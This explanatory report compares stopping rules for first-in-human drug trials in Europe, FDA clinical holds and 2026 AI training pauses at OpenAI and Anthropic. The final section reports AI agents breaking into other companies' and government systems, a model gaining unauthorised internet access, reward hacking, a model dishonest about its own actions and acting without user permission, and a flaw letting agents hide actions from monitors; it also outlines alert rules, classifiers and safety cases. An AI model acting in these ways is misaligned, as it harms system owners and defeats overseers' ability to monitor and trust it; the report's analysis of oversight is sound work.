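EMA says that after a severe or serious reaction, the sponsor should inform investigators and participants as soon as possible, and in any case before the next planned dose. At Rennes this would have meant telling the other seven volunteers before eight o'clock on Monday. EMA doesn't require staff to ask participants whether they still want to take part, though d'Autume and Duhamel point out that French law already required this.

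The sponsor must set up its reporting process before the trial starts, which should prevent the kind of confusion Bial and Biotrial had over who reported what. If a healthy volunteer has an unexpected serious reaction, the sponsor should also tell the national authorities "without undue delay". EMA gives no deadline in hours in that passage, so a company could still argue, as Biotrial did, about when the delay became undue.

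EMA says the clinic and its nearest intensive care unit should agree on who does what when a patient is transferred. Such an agreement would have helped in Rennes, where the two sides disagreed about whose job it was to call. But EMA doesn't require staff to delay other volunteers' doses until the hospital reports back.

### Independent experts remain optional

EMA asks sponsors only to consider including independent experts, who must be "(at least) external to the study", so a physician employed by the same sponsor on a different trial could apparently qualify. The industry had taken a similar position ten years earlier. At a workshop on the 2007 draft, Hammond presented the view of EFPIA, the European drug companies' association, that a sponsor "may" consider an independent safety monitoring board.

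D'Autume and Duhamel didn't ask for compulsory independence either. One of their 19 recommendations was to consider when a trial should have an independent monitoring committee and how to make one effective. They thought a committee would be most useful between cohorts, when having one might make it easier to wait longer before the next dose. They also thought getting a committee's opinion in time on the morning of 11 January would have been practically impossible.

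Their argument is good, but it applies only to urgent decisions. An outsider with a veto over dose increases wouldn't need to be available on a Sunday night. Bial and Biotrial had 19 days between the last 20 mg dose and the first 50 mg dose, which was long enough for an outsider to ask about the missing blood levels.

ANSM has gone further than the guideline in practice. Its deputy director said in 2018 that the agency often asked sponsors to add a data and safety monitoring board to their plans. Such boards normally advise the sponsor, so adding one may provide an independent opinion without giving anyone independent the power to stop the trial.

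### What France changed

France's Ministère des affaires sociales et de la santé issued *Circulaire DGS/PP1 no 2016-61* (2016) on 1 March, after the inspectors' interim findings but before their final report. According to d'Autume and Duhamel, the circular requires a first-in-human trial to stop immediately if a serious adverse event puts a volunteer in hospital, whatever the suspected cause. The sponsor and investigator must then produce enough evidence to justify resuming. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is where Thiokol's engineers thought it should have been before the Challenger launch.

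The French rule will stop more trials unnecessarily than EMA's. In Pfizer's 394 trials with healthy volunteers, about 34 people had a serious adverse event. If each was in a different trial and went to hospital, the French rule would have suspended about one trial in 12. About half of the events were unrelated to the drug or the study procedures, so EMA's rule would have stopped no more than about one trial in 23. Neither figure seems high for trials in which the volunteers get no medical benefit.

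The inspectors supported the rule but wanted trials to resume quickly after, say, a road accident. They considered three ways to lift a suspension:

- ANSM could decide, which would protect volunteers best but might be slow.
- The sponsor and investigator could decide, provided that they documented their evidence and told ANSM immediately.
- An independent committee's agreement could be compulsory, on top of either of the other two, but the inspectors thought this would hardly allow a quick restart.

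The inspectors preferred to leave the decision to restart to the sponsor and investigator, because this kept the main responsibility with them while allowing ANSM to step in. This works well for the road accident. It is less convincing when the cause is unclear, since it would have left the restart at Rennes to the two companies that had chosen the dose. A compromise would be to let the sponsor and investigator restart on their own only if the event was clearly unrelated to the drug. The inspectors also considered whether a sponsor might delay sending a volunteer to hospital to avoid a suspension, but thought the risk was small.

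Their other proposals were more practical. After any serious event, they wanted an emergency group to meet at once, even at night or on a holiday. Staff would then take blood and urine samples from the whole cohort. They also wanted clinics and hospitals to have agreements about sharing information, and ANSM to have a telephone line that somebody always answers.

New French rules followed in November 2016, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Touraine renforce la sécurité des volontaires* (2016). The sponsor of a first-in-human trial must suspend use of the drug after any new safety fact, and report new facts in healthy volunteers to ANSM, the ethics committee and the regional health agency. The rules also assign trials to ethics committees by lot, a method parliament had voted for in 2012. This should prevent one company from supplying most of a committee's work, as Biotrial had done.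 But ANSM alone now handles the scientific and methodological analysis, whereas d'Autume and Duhamel had wanted ethics committees to stay free to comment on anything that affected volunteers' safety. The change may leave one fewer reviewer to question the dose steps, though neither body had questioned them at Rennes.

In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the health minister gave Biotrial one month from the publication of the inspectors' report to submit its action plan or lose its licence to run trials at the site.

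### Objections from the industry

In September 2018 the European Federation for Exploratory Medicines Development, an association for people who run early drug trials, held a meeting about the new guideline in Leuven, Belgium. More than 100 people came, and about nine in ten worked for contractors, consultancies, sponsors or trial sites. In a vote of 69 people at the end, 48 percent called the guideline constructive, 51 percent called it both constructive and disruptive, and nobody called it only disruptive.

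The main argument at the meeting was about sentinels, which EMA expects in every cohort, including those taking repeated doses, unless the sponsor justifies leaving them out. Many attendees found this difficult to organise and thought it unnecessary if earlier single doses had already covered the exposure. Regulators replied that a sponsor who leaves out sentinels must explain why there is no risk. They favoured starting one person on the drug and one on placebo at least 24 to 48 hours before the others. The UK regulator was willing to accept a trial without sentinels with a suitable justification from the sponsor.

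Neither side's approach would have helped much at Rennes. The industry's exemption would have covered the 50 mg cohort, and the regulators' 48-hour wait would have passed without incident. A sentinel would have had to start at least five days ahead to protect the rest of the cohort, and a delay that long would add most of a week to every cohort. Some participants raised the underlying problem, that repeated doses may cause trouble only once the drug has built up in the body.

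Participants also asked why they could no longer look for the maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers, which had been common about ten years earlier. The regulators answered that researchers can find it only by reaching a toxic dose, which is no longer acceptable in healthy people. A sponsor may exceed the expected treatment dose if it has a good reason and stays clearly below toxic levels. This answer undermines Biotrial's argument that one purpose of its trial was to find where poorly tolerated effects began.

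The most worrying answers were about differences between countries. Of 60 respondents, 88 percent said regulators applied the guideline differently across Europe. Of 66, 89 percent said companies shop around for the country with the lowest hurdles, mostly to save time. If that is right, a sponsor that doesn't want the monitoring board ANSM asks for may be able to run the trial elsewhere. The regulators pointed to joint training, regular meetings and a forthcoming EU regulation.

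There was little hard information on cost. D'Autume and Duhamel included a simulation of staggered dosing with their 2016 report. It suggested that the extra protection might be very small and not worth the cost, though they warned that it didn't cover every scenario.

### Whether practice changed

There is little good evidence on how much the guideline changed practice. The federation surveyed about 1,000 people before the meeting, and 125 replied, most of them with long experience of first-in-human trials. Although 68 percent reported little or no change to their stopping rules, more than 90 percent thought the guideline as a whole was a marked change from current practice. Those who changed little may already have had strict rules, or they may have wrongly thought their rules were strict enough, since the Rennes protocol had also looked ordinary.

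In 2018, months after the guideline took effect, some sponsors were still submitting protocols with the kinds of gaps it was meant to close. Germany's regulator said that unclear stopping criteria and missing sentinels were among the most common problems it asked sponsors to correct. ANSM often received protocols with poorly defined stopping rules or too little opportunity to review data between cohorts. The UK agency, however, had not raised more objections than before and had rejected no trial for failing to follow the guideline.

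The new rules don't seem to have slowed approvals in France. ANSM took 71 to 80 days to decide on an early-phase trial in 2017 and about 41 days from May 2018 onward, and it attributed the drop to a more efficient process. France also planned inspections of its licensed trial sites under the Ministère des affaires sociales et de la santé's *Instruction no DGS/PP1/2016/208* (2016). Comparing the stopping rules in protocols from before and after 2018 would be a better test of the rules than these figures, and regulators already have the protocols.

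The EU regulation that the Leuven regulators were counting on replaced the old directive on 31 January 2022, according to ANSM's *Médicaments*. ECRIN's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* notes that the 2017 guideline also applies under the new law, and the guideline was still on EMA's website in August 2026, under *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials*. The latest international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), doesn't give independent monitors the final decision either.

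## The FDA's clinical hold

In the United States, the strongest outside check on a drug trial is the clinical hold, an FDA order that blocks a trial from starting or suspends one under way. A sponsor that disagrees can appeal but must comply in the meantime. However, the rules give the FDA no regular role in choosing the next dose, and once a trial is running, the agency learns about problems mainly from the sponsor.

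### How a hold works

Before testing a new drug in people for the first time, a sponsor sends the FDA an application with its animal results, manufacturing details and protocol. Under the regulations in eCFR, it must then wait 30 days unless the agency lets the trial begin sooner. If the FDA hasn't imposed a hold by then, the trial may begin without the agency's approval.

The FDA can put a phase I trial on hold for any of these reasons:

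- Participants face an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators lack the training or experience to run the trial.
- The investigator brochure, the sponsor's summary of what is known about the drug, is misleading, wrong or seriously incomplete.
- The application lacks the information needed to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial excludes men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to reproduction.

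The FDA can impose a hold because information is missing, without showing that a dose is dangerous. A weak design is not one of the listed grounds for holding a phase I trial, but from phase II onwards it can justify a hold by itself.

Under a partial hold, the FDA stops only some of the work. It might allow doses up to 100 mg but forbid 200 mg, or let current participants stay on the drug but bar new ones from joining. It did the latter in a phase II trial of lorigerlimab, an antibody for gynaecological cancers. The developer, MacroGenics (2026), announced in April that the FDA had lifted the hold and that new patients would join under a revised protocol, with added precautions against harm to the blood and heart.

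Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before it orders a hold. The director of the division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, can give the order by telephone and must explain it in writing within 30 days. Under a full hold on a running trial, no new participants may start the drug. Those already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

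To restart the trial, the sponsor has to answer every issue in the order, and the FDA then has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why not. If the agency misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped, whereas a missed deadline on a new application lets the trial begin. The sponsor can ask for reconsideration and suggest outside experts, but the FDA still decides. At Gulfstream, the people who explained the G650's first two rolls also decided that their explanations were good enough, which a sponsor on hold can't do.

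### What the FDA sees, and when

FDA reviewers don't work for the sponsor, so they don't risk losing its next contract by stopping a trial. The FDA also receives reports from every company testing a similar drug in the United States, while a safety review committee normally studies only the results of its own trial.

The committee sees each cohort's results before the next dose, but the FDA normally doesn't. The application covers a planned series of doses, so the sponsor can raise the dose as the protocol allows without asking the FDA again. Federal regulations (eCFR) give the sponsor up to seven calendar days to report an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. For other serious and unexpected reactions, the limit is 15 days after the sponsor decides that the event qualifies. An event qualifies only if there is some evidence that the drug caused it.

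The seven-day reporting limit can run past the end of dosing in a phase I trial. Suppose volunteers are due ten daily doses, as at Rennes, and the sponsor learns of a life-threatening reaction on day six. The report is due by day 13, three days after the last dose. The rules say to report "as soon as possible", and the FDA can terminate a sponsor's whole application for failing to report promptly. But that penalty would come afterwards, and the people running the trial would still decide whether to give the next dose on day seven.

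### How often the FDA uses it

The FDA's drugs centre was receiving about 1,500 initial applications a year in fiscal 2013, and an FDA study found that more than 90 percent of that year's could proceed without a hold. One of the researchers discusses the results in FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* The most common reason for a hold was product quality, meaning how the sponsor made and tested the drug. More than half of the holds ended within a year, including 76 percent of those on drugs for rare diseases and 45 percent of those on drugs for common ones. A hold may never end because the sponsor gave up on the drug, rather than because the FDA refused to lift it.

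The FDA has mostly placed clinical holds on cancer drugs before phase I trials begin. In 2020 it published an analysis of applications submitted from 2014 to 2017, summarised in an article that Awesome Capital (2024) reposted. Of 956 products, 75 (about 8 percent) were put on hold. Two-thirds of these holds came before a phase I trial had begun, usually because of concerns about safety, the first dose, the plan for raising the dose, or who could take part. The other holds, on about 25 products (2.6 percent of the total), came later.

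The available counts don't clearly show whether holds are becoming more common. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018), the FDA sent 398 hold letters in fiscal 2014 and 540 in fiscal 2017, a third of them for partial holds. The Wall Street Journal counted 747 holds in 2022, based on records it obtained from the FDA. Yet Pink Sheet reports only 380 for the drugs centre in fiscal 2022, which it calls the highest total in 12 years. The 70 holds that the centre for biological products placed on gene and cell therapies that year explain little of the difference. These counts probably measure different things, so comparing them is risky.

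The Journal's own series at least allows a comparison over time. Holds rose by 66 percent from 2014 to 2021, while applications rose by 43 percent:

1.66 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.16

Holds per application therefore rose by about 16 percent. Stricter reviewers, weaker applications or riskier kinds of drug could each have caused this.

### Intellia's gene-editing trials

Two holds on the American company Intellia Therapeutics show how the stages follow one another. Its trials were in phase III, so nobody was raising the dose, but the same rules on stopping and restarting apply in phase I. The company was testing nex-z, a treatment that edits a gene to stop the body making a harmful protein. One trial, Magnitude, enrolled patients whose hearts the protein had damaged. The other, Magnitude-2, was for patients with nerve damage. Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials*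 describes what happened:

1. In autumn 2025, a patient in Magnitude had a grade 4 liver reaction, the most severe grade short of death.
2. Intellia paused dosing voluntarily.
3. The FDA put both trials on hold.
4. Shortly afterwards, Intellia disclosed that the patient had died. The reported cause was septic shock, and the patient had several other illnesses, but the company thought its treatment had probably caused the liver injury.
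5. In late January 2026, the FDA lifted the hold on Magnitude-2. Intellia added liver tests and other measures to avoid treating patients at particular risk, and raised the planned enrolment from 50 to 60.
6. Magnitude stayed on hold. Its patients tend to be older, and it had already recruited more than 650 of an expected 1,200.

Intellia had already stopped dosing when the FDA acted, so the hold mainly affected the restart. Before the hold, the company could have resumed dosing when its own managers were satisfied. Its shares rose 12 percent on the news that one trial could go ahead, which suggests how much the FDA's decision mattered to the company financially.

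The FDA also stopped a trial in which the liver reaction hadn't occurred, which was sensible because both groups were receiving the same treatment. It could then release the trials separately once it had reason to think one group was safer than the other. The hold came too late to change anything for the patients already treated, because their gene edits can't be reversed.

### Fees, politics and faster countries

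Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. This gives the agency a conflict of interest like the one a phase I unit has with its clients, but much weaker, because a sponsor can't punish a reviewer by taking its application to a rival American agency. The FDA does have a faint financial interest in drugs that succeed, since the fee for a new drug is due when the company applies to sell it, and a drug that fails in phase I never brings one in. I doubt that this influences anyone looking at a cohort's liver tests.

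Political pressure is a more serious threat. Karim Mikhail, then acting head of the FDA's centre for biological products, wrote in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that President Trump and the health secretary had directed the FDA to use every tool it had to win back early trials from other countries. BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials* reported that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, had been forced out in May. Critics had accused the agency's senior leaders of interfering in a programme of very fast drug reviews.

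A dispute over peptides, short chains of amino acids that people take for "wellness", is probably the best example of how politicians can bypass the scientists without having to change their minds. FDA staff urged caution about seven unapproved peptides because the data had large gaps, but an advisory committee voted to let pharmacies prepare six of them on prescription. As Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) explains, the health department then announced its own policy of not taking action against pharmacies that did so.

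None of this involved a clinical hold. But the regulation states only that the division director "usually" lifts a hold, and it doesn't forbid a more senior official from doing so. The commissioner can also impose a hold in the public interest on some trials that aren't designed to be well controlled. The division director's independence from the sponsor is therefore much better protected than independence from the government.

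The government is pressing because of foreign competition. Mikhail wrote that a phase I trial can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that China now offers a 30-working-day review for some innovative drugs. Australia lets sponsors begin dosing within five to six weeks, without a regulator first reviewing the study data, and offers a generous tax rebate.

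The FDA's 30-day wait can't explain much of this difference, because the Chinese review is longer, at 30 working days, or about six weeks. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director who now works for a contract research organisation, says in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that most early delays arise at the trial sites. Her employer's business depends on such trials, so she has no obvious reason to play down a regulatory obstacle.

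### The cost of a needless hold

The best argument against using holds freely is that delays harm sick people. In *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs* (BioSpace, 2026), a physician points out that some patients measure progress in months. If an early trial moves abroad, they lose their chance to join it at home. Patients who follow the trial overseas often lose the protection of having the FDA oversee its protocol.

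Holds can delay trials that never receive one. Mikhail says that sponsors fear them and routinely submit more data than the FDA needs. Suppose that 100 sponsors each spend three months on unnecessary studies, and that the FDA holds eight of their trials for a year each:

- delay from unnecessary studies: 100 × 3 = 300 months
- delay from holds: 8 × 12 = 96 months

The three months are invented, but the example shows why counting holds may miss most of the burden they impose. The FDA might reduce that burden without tolerating more risk if it said more clearly what a first trial requires. Sponsors could then stop guessing, and the agency could still hold the trials that worried it.

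A clinical hold, like holding back a dose, is hardest on patients with no other treatment, though delaying a trial in healthy volunteers can also make future patients wait longer for the drug.

### The pilot of 2026

In June 2026 the US health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of measures to speed up early trials. Officials hoped to cut six to 12 months from phase I timelines, according to Fierce Biotech's *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials*. One official said career staff had begun much of the work long before Makary left, so it would be unfair to treat the whole plan as political.

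The measure closest to clinical holds is a pilot programme. The FDA (2026) announced its final design on 15 September, with applications open until 30 October. Each sponsor works with an outside research institution, which advises on the animal studies, manufacturing and trial plan. The FDA reviews each part of the application as it arrives. It hopes to impose fewer holds by finding problems early enough for them to be fixed. By November the acting commissioner had reported significant public interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

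The expedited IND pilot does not change the FDA's legal power to impose a clinical hold. *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) describes the pilot as a change to what happens before the 30-day clock starts. Mondaq's *FDA Opens Applications For New Pilot To Shorten Drug Approval Times* notes that the standards for a hold stay the same and the FDA still decides.

The pilot's weak point is the outside institution, which can be a contract research organisation and applies jointly with the sponsor. A firm that hopes for more work from the sponsor would then be advising on whether the application is good enough, which is uncomfortably close to SFBC's arrangement with its review boards. The MRCT Center's *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) supported the aim of faster trials but warned of conflicts of interest and asked for stronger safeguards for independence. The National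 Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) opposed the pilot as proposed, though it accepted that such partnerships could improve applications.

The number of holds would also be a poor measure of the pilot program's success. It could fall because sponsors fixed problems earlier, or because reviewers who had spent months helping with an application found it awkward to reject. A better test would compare the rates of serious reactions in pilot and ordinary trials, although this could take years because each trial has so few participants.

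Some members of Congress want to consider a bigger change. The House committee that drafts the FDA's budget told the agency to study a pilot of an Australian-style notification scheme, according to BioSpace. If sponsors only had to notify the FDA, the agency could no longer object before the first dose. In its analysis of cancer drugs, about 50 of the 75 holds came before anyone took the drug.

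## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused parts of their AI training in 2026. Most of these pauses followed incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, accessed computer systems without permission. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again, whereas a drug's sponsor can't lift a clinical hold by itself.

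### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, and only this threshold can hold up training.

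Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That wording doesn't guarantee that either body sees a particular decision before training goes ahead, and the board can't reverse a decision it hasn't heard about.

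Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left it to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, and the company pledged to pause development if they weren't. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

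The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. The argument against it is that the new condition depends on the competition rather than the danger. If two companies are level and both have unsafe models, neither has a lead, so neither has to pause. The pledge would therefore not apply when the race was closest, when a company is most tempted to hurry.

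### OpenAI's two reasons to stop in August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided one workload at a time what could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer.

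The second reason was a model called Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that threshold down in advance, and it acted without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it. Uncertainty therefore counted against going ahead, as it should have at the Challenger teleconference. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

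Reports differ on what the threshold obliged OpenAI to do. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says it required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. In practice, the threshold worked more like a partial clinical hold than a full one. Some Astra training continued because it already met the new security rules, while a significant number of other workloads waited.

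The two-week pause was not based on a comparable criterion. OpenAI described it as acting on a commitment to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". That commitment covers what to do once someone has judged the risk, but not how to judge it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the break-in.

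### The restart on 28 August

On 18 August OpenAI said it would hold its largest run while it trained on a smaller scale, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. This is a sensible build-up, like flying slower test points first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

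OpenAI worked out those requirements during the hold. It didn't publish how much evidence would be enough or say who approved the restart. It is also unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, because OpenAI first called it "planned" and later said it had "restarted" it. A drug sponsor in that position would at least have to amend its protocol.

The evidence for releasing Astra was more detailed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, but it gave no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether it set the standard before or after seeing the result.

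OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems when given extremely hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a clean record has the same weakness here as in a small cohort of volunteers. If there were 100 tests, no attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence:

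1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 300 attempts. The number matters because developers may run a cyber evaluation many thousands of times.

### When nobody answers an alert

A training run, like a test flight, continues until someone stops it, but OpenAI's August rules are meant to make pausing the default after the most serious alerts. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm was false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

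This is better than in Rennes, where dosing continued by default, but a person still has to pause the run. The monitoring system may take up to 30 minutes to send the alert after detecting the activity, so even if everything works as planned, an hour could pass before anyone stops the run.

In late September OpenAI proposed a firmer default. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That would deal with a team that is asleep, but the August rule would still be needed for an engineer who acknowledges the alert and then can't decide.

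OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power it uses. This gives a company some reason to leave its less risky work unmonitored, and before August OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous.

### Anthropic's halts and the flags that staff dismissed

Anthropic also stopped work after incidents this summer, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two main halts. The company stopped outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also closed its higher-risk training environments to unreleased models for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, with tools and a scoring system, that a model practises on.

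The conditions for reopening were fairly concrete. Anthropic's own evaluations resumed once it had, among other things, a classifier that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluations resumed under practices that Anthropic asked every tester to commit to, including checking before each evaluation that the model is properly isolated and ending the exercise if it goes beyond its permitted scope. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments stayed closed until an improved classifier was ready, and others until staff could review them by hand, so work there would stay stopped if a reviewer did nothing.

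Anthropic doesn't name the people who ordered or lifted the halts. Neither company mentions an existing rule requiring it to halt training after such an incident.

Anthropic had made two related decisions earlier in the year without waiting for an outside incident. In February it discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without properly doing the task. It resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned the behaviour. Physicians can't restore a patient to an earlier state in this way. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were creating them faster than they could check them, but training continued. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems, and every repaired one had to pass a new review before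 being used in another run.

In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training too long. Gulfstream's engineers dismissed the G650's second roll in much the same way. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires the same kind of judgement, but faster and in the middle of the night, so its success may depend on how strictly staff interpret the word "conclusively".

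The evidence behind a go decision can also be wrong even when nobody dismisses it. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release hadn't revealed problems this severe in its models. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved.

### OpenAI stops again in September

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in late September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to different incidents and notes that it was the company's second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October. Press Trust of India dates the research model's incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at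 most 11 days if that incident caused it.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. It also barred models in training from the live internet. Attacking its own defences was a much better test than waiting to see whether anything else went wrong. But OpenAI ran the test entirely by itself, and it disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

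METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, reported on 22 October that a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that OpenAI needed approval from either organisation for the restart.

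The first restart, in August, followed new requirements that OpenAI considered sufficient, but the company stopped again within weeks. The second stop is a good reason to want somebody other than the training team to judge whether the fixes are enough. It doesn't prove that the August decision was careless, since a new flaw may be unrelated to the old ones.

### Cancelling a release is not stopping training

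At the end of September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more often dishonest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI said this model wasn't among those whose training it had paused.

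Staff tested the model, disliked the results and kept it from the public without an incident forcing them to, which is how a go/no-go decision should work. Jain, however, compared the model with the previous one, and a standard of "no worse than the last one" would pass an unsafe model if the previous one was equally unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

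Withholding a model from the public protects the people who would have used it, but doesn't necessarily slow the development of more capable models. OpenAI hoped to produce later versions of GPT-6 by training the same base model with more reinforcement learning. A training pause, by contrast, delays the next model but leaves existing models on sale.

Use by a company's own employees falls between training and release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The suspension would not have shown up in a training schedule or release date.

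### A delay with no incident behind it

In late November Anthropic announced a different sort of pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, so it delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei stressed that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

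This was a decision not to start a step, so there was time to debate it and no run to interrupt. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those figures show effort but don't measure how close Anthropic is to its new standard. If Anthropic hasn't met the standard by January, it will face a harder decision, with the date already public.

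Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic accepted a delay that its revised policy might not have required. This supports the company's claim that it can be careful without a binding pledge, but its competitors can't count on it to accept a delay next time.

Here are the main decisions side by side:

| Decision | What stopped | What prompted it | Condition or date for resuming |
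|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Incident | Stronger security and monitoring |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | Work that didn't meet new security rules | Criterion written beforehand | Each workload had to meet the rules |
| OpenAI's largest run | One large training run | Incident and concern about Astra | New requirements; 28 August |
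| Anthropic's evaluations | Cyber tests of unreleased models | Incidents | New monitoring and rules for testers |
| Anthropic's environments | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Incidents | Classifier or manual review |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training of the most capable models | Incident | Security fixes; 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Test results | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic's next model | Start of pretraining | Higher standard | Planned for January |

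Only the limits on Astra clearly followed a published criterion. No list of criteria can cover every surprise, as the Bell 525's unexpected vibration showed, so some stops will always depend on judgement. But after this summer, an agent breaking into somebody else's computers is no longer a surprise, and a developer could now write a rule that any such break-in halts the training of similar models until somebody explains it, much as France suspends a first-in-human trial after a hospital admission.

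### Arguing for a run before it starts

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. On 29 September OpenAI applied it to reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The team that wants a run would have to submit its safety case first, so it would bear the burden of proof.

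The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the argument's three parts. The team should show that its training doesn't reward cheating, that the model can't escape its environment, and that monitors will catch it if it misbehaves. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block a run. Those thresholds would fully qualify as stop criteria if the team sets them before it sees the results.

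Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. IT之家 lists a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Suppose each reviewer would spot a bad argument half the time. If they judged independently, all three would miss it only about one time in eight:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

They wouldn't be fully independent, since they would read the same document and work for the same company. An incomplete safety case could mislead all of them, as incomplete data can mislead a dose committee. OpenAI also recommends keeping agents' records in a form that nobody can alter, which would at least let investigators check the safety case against what happened.

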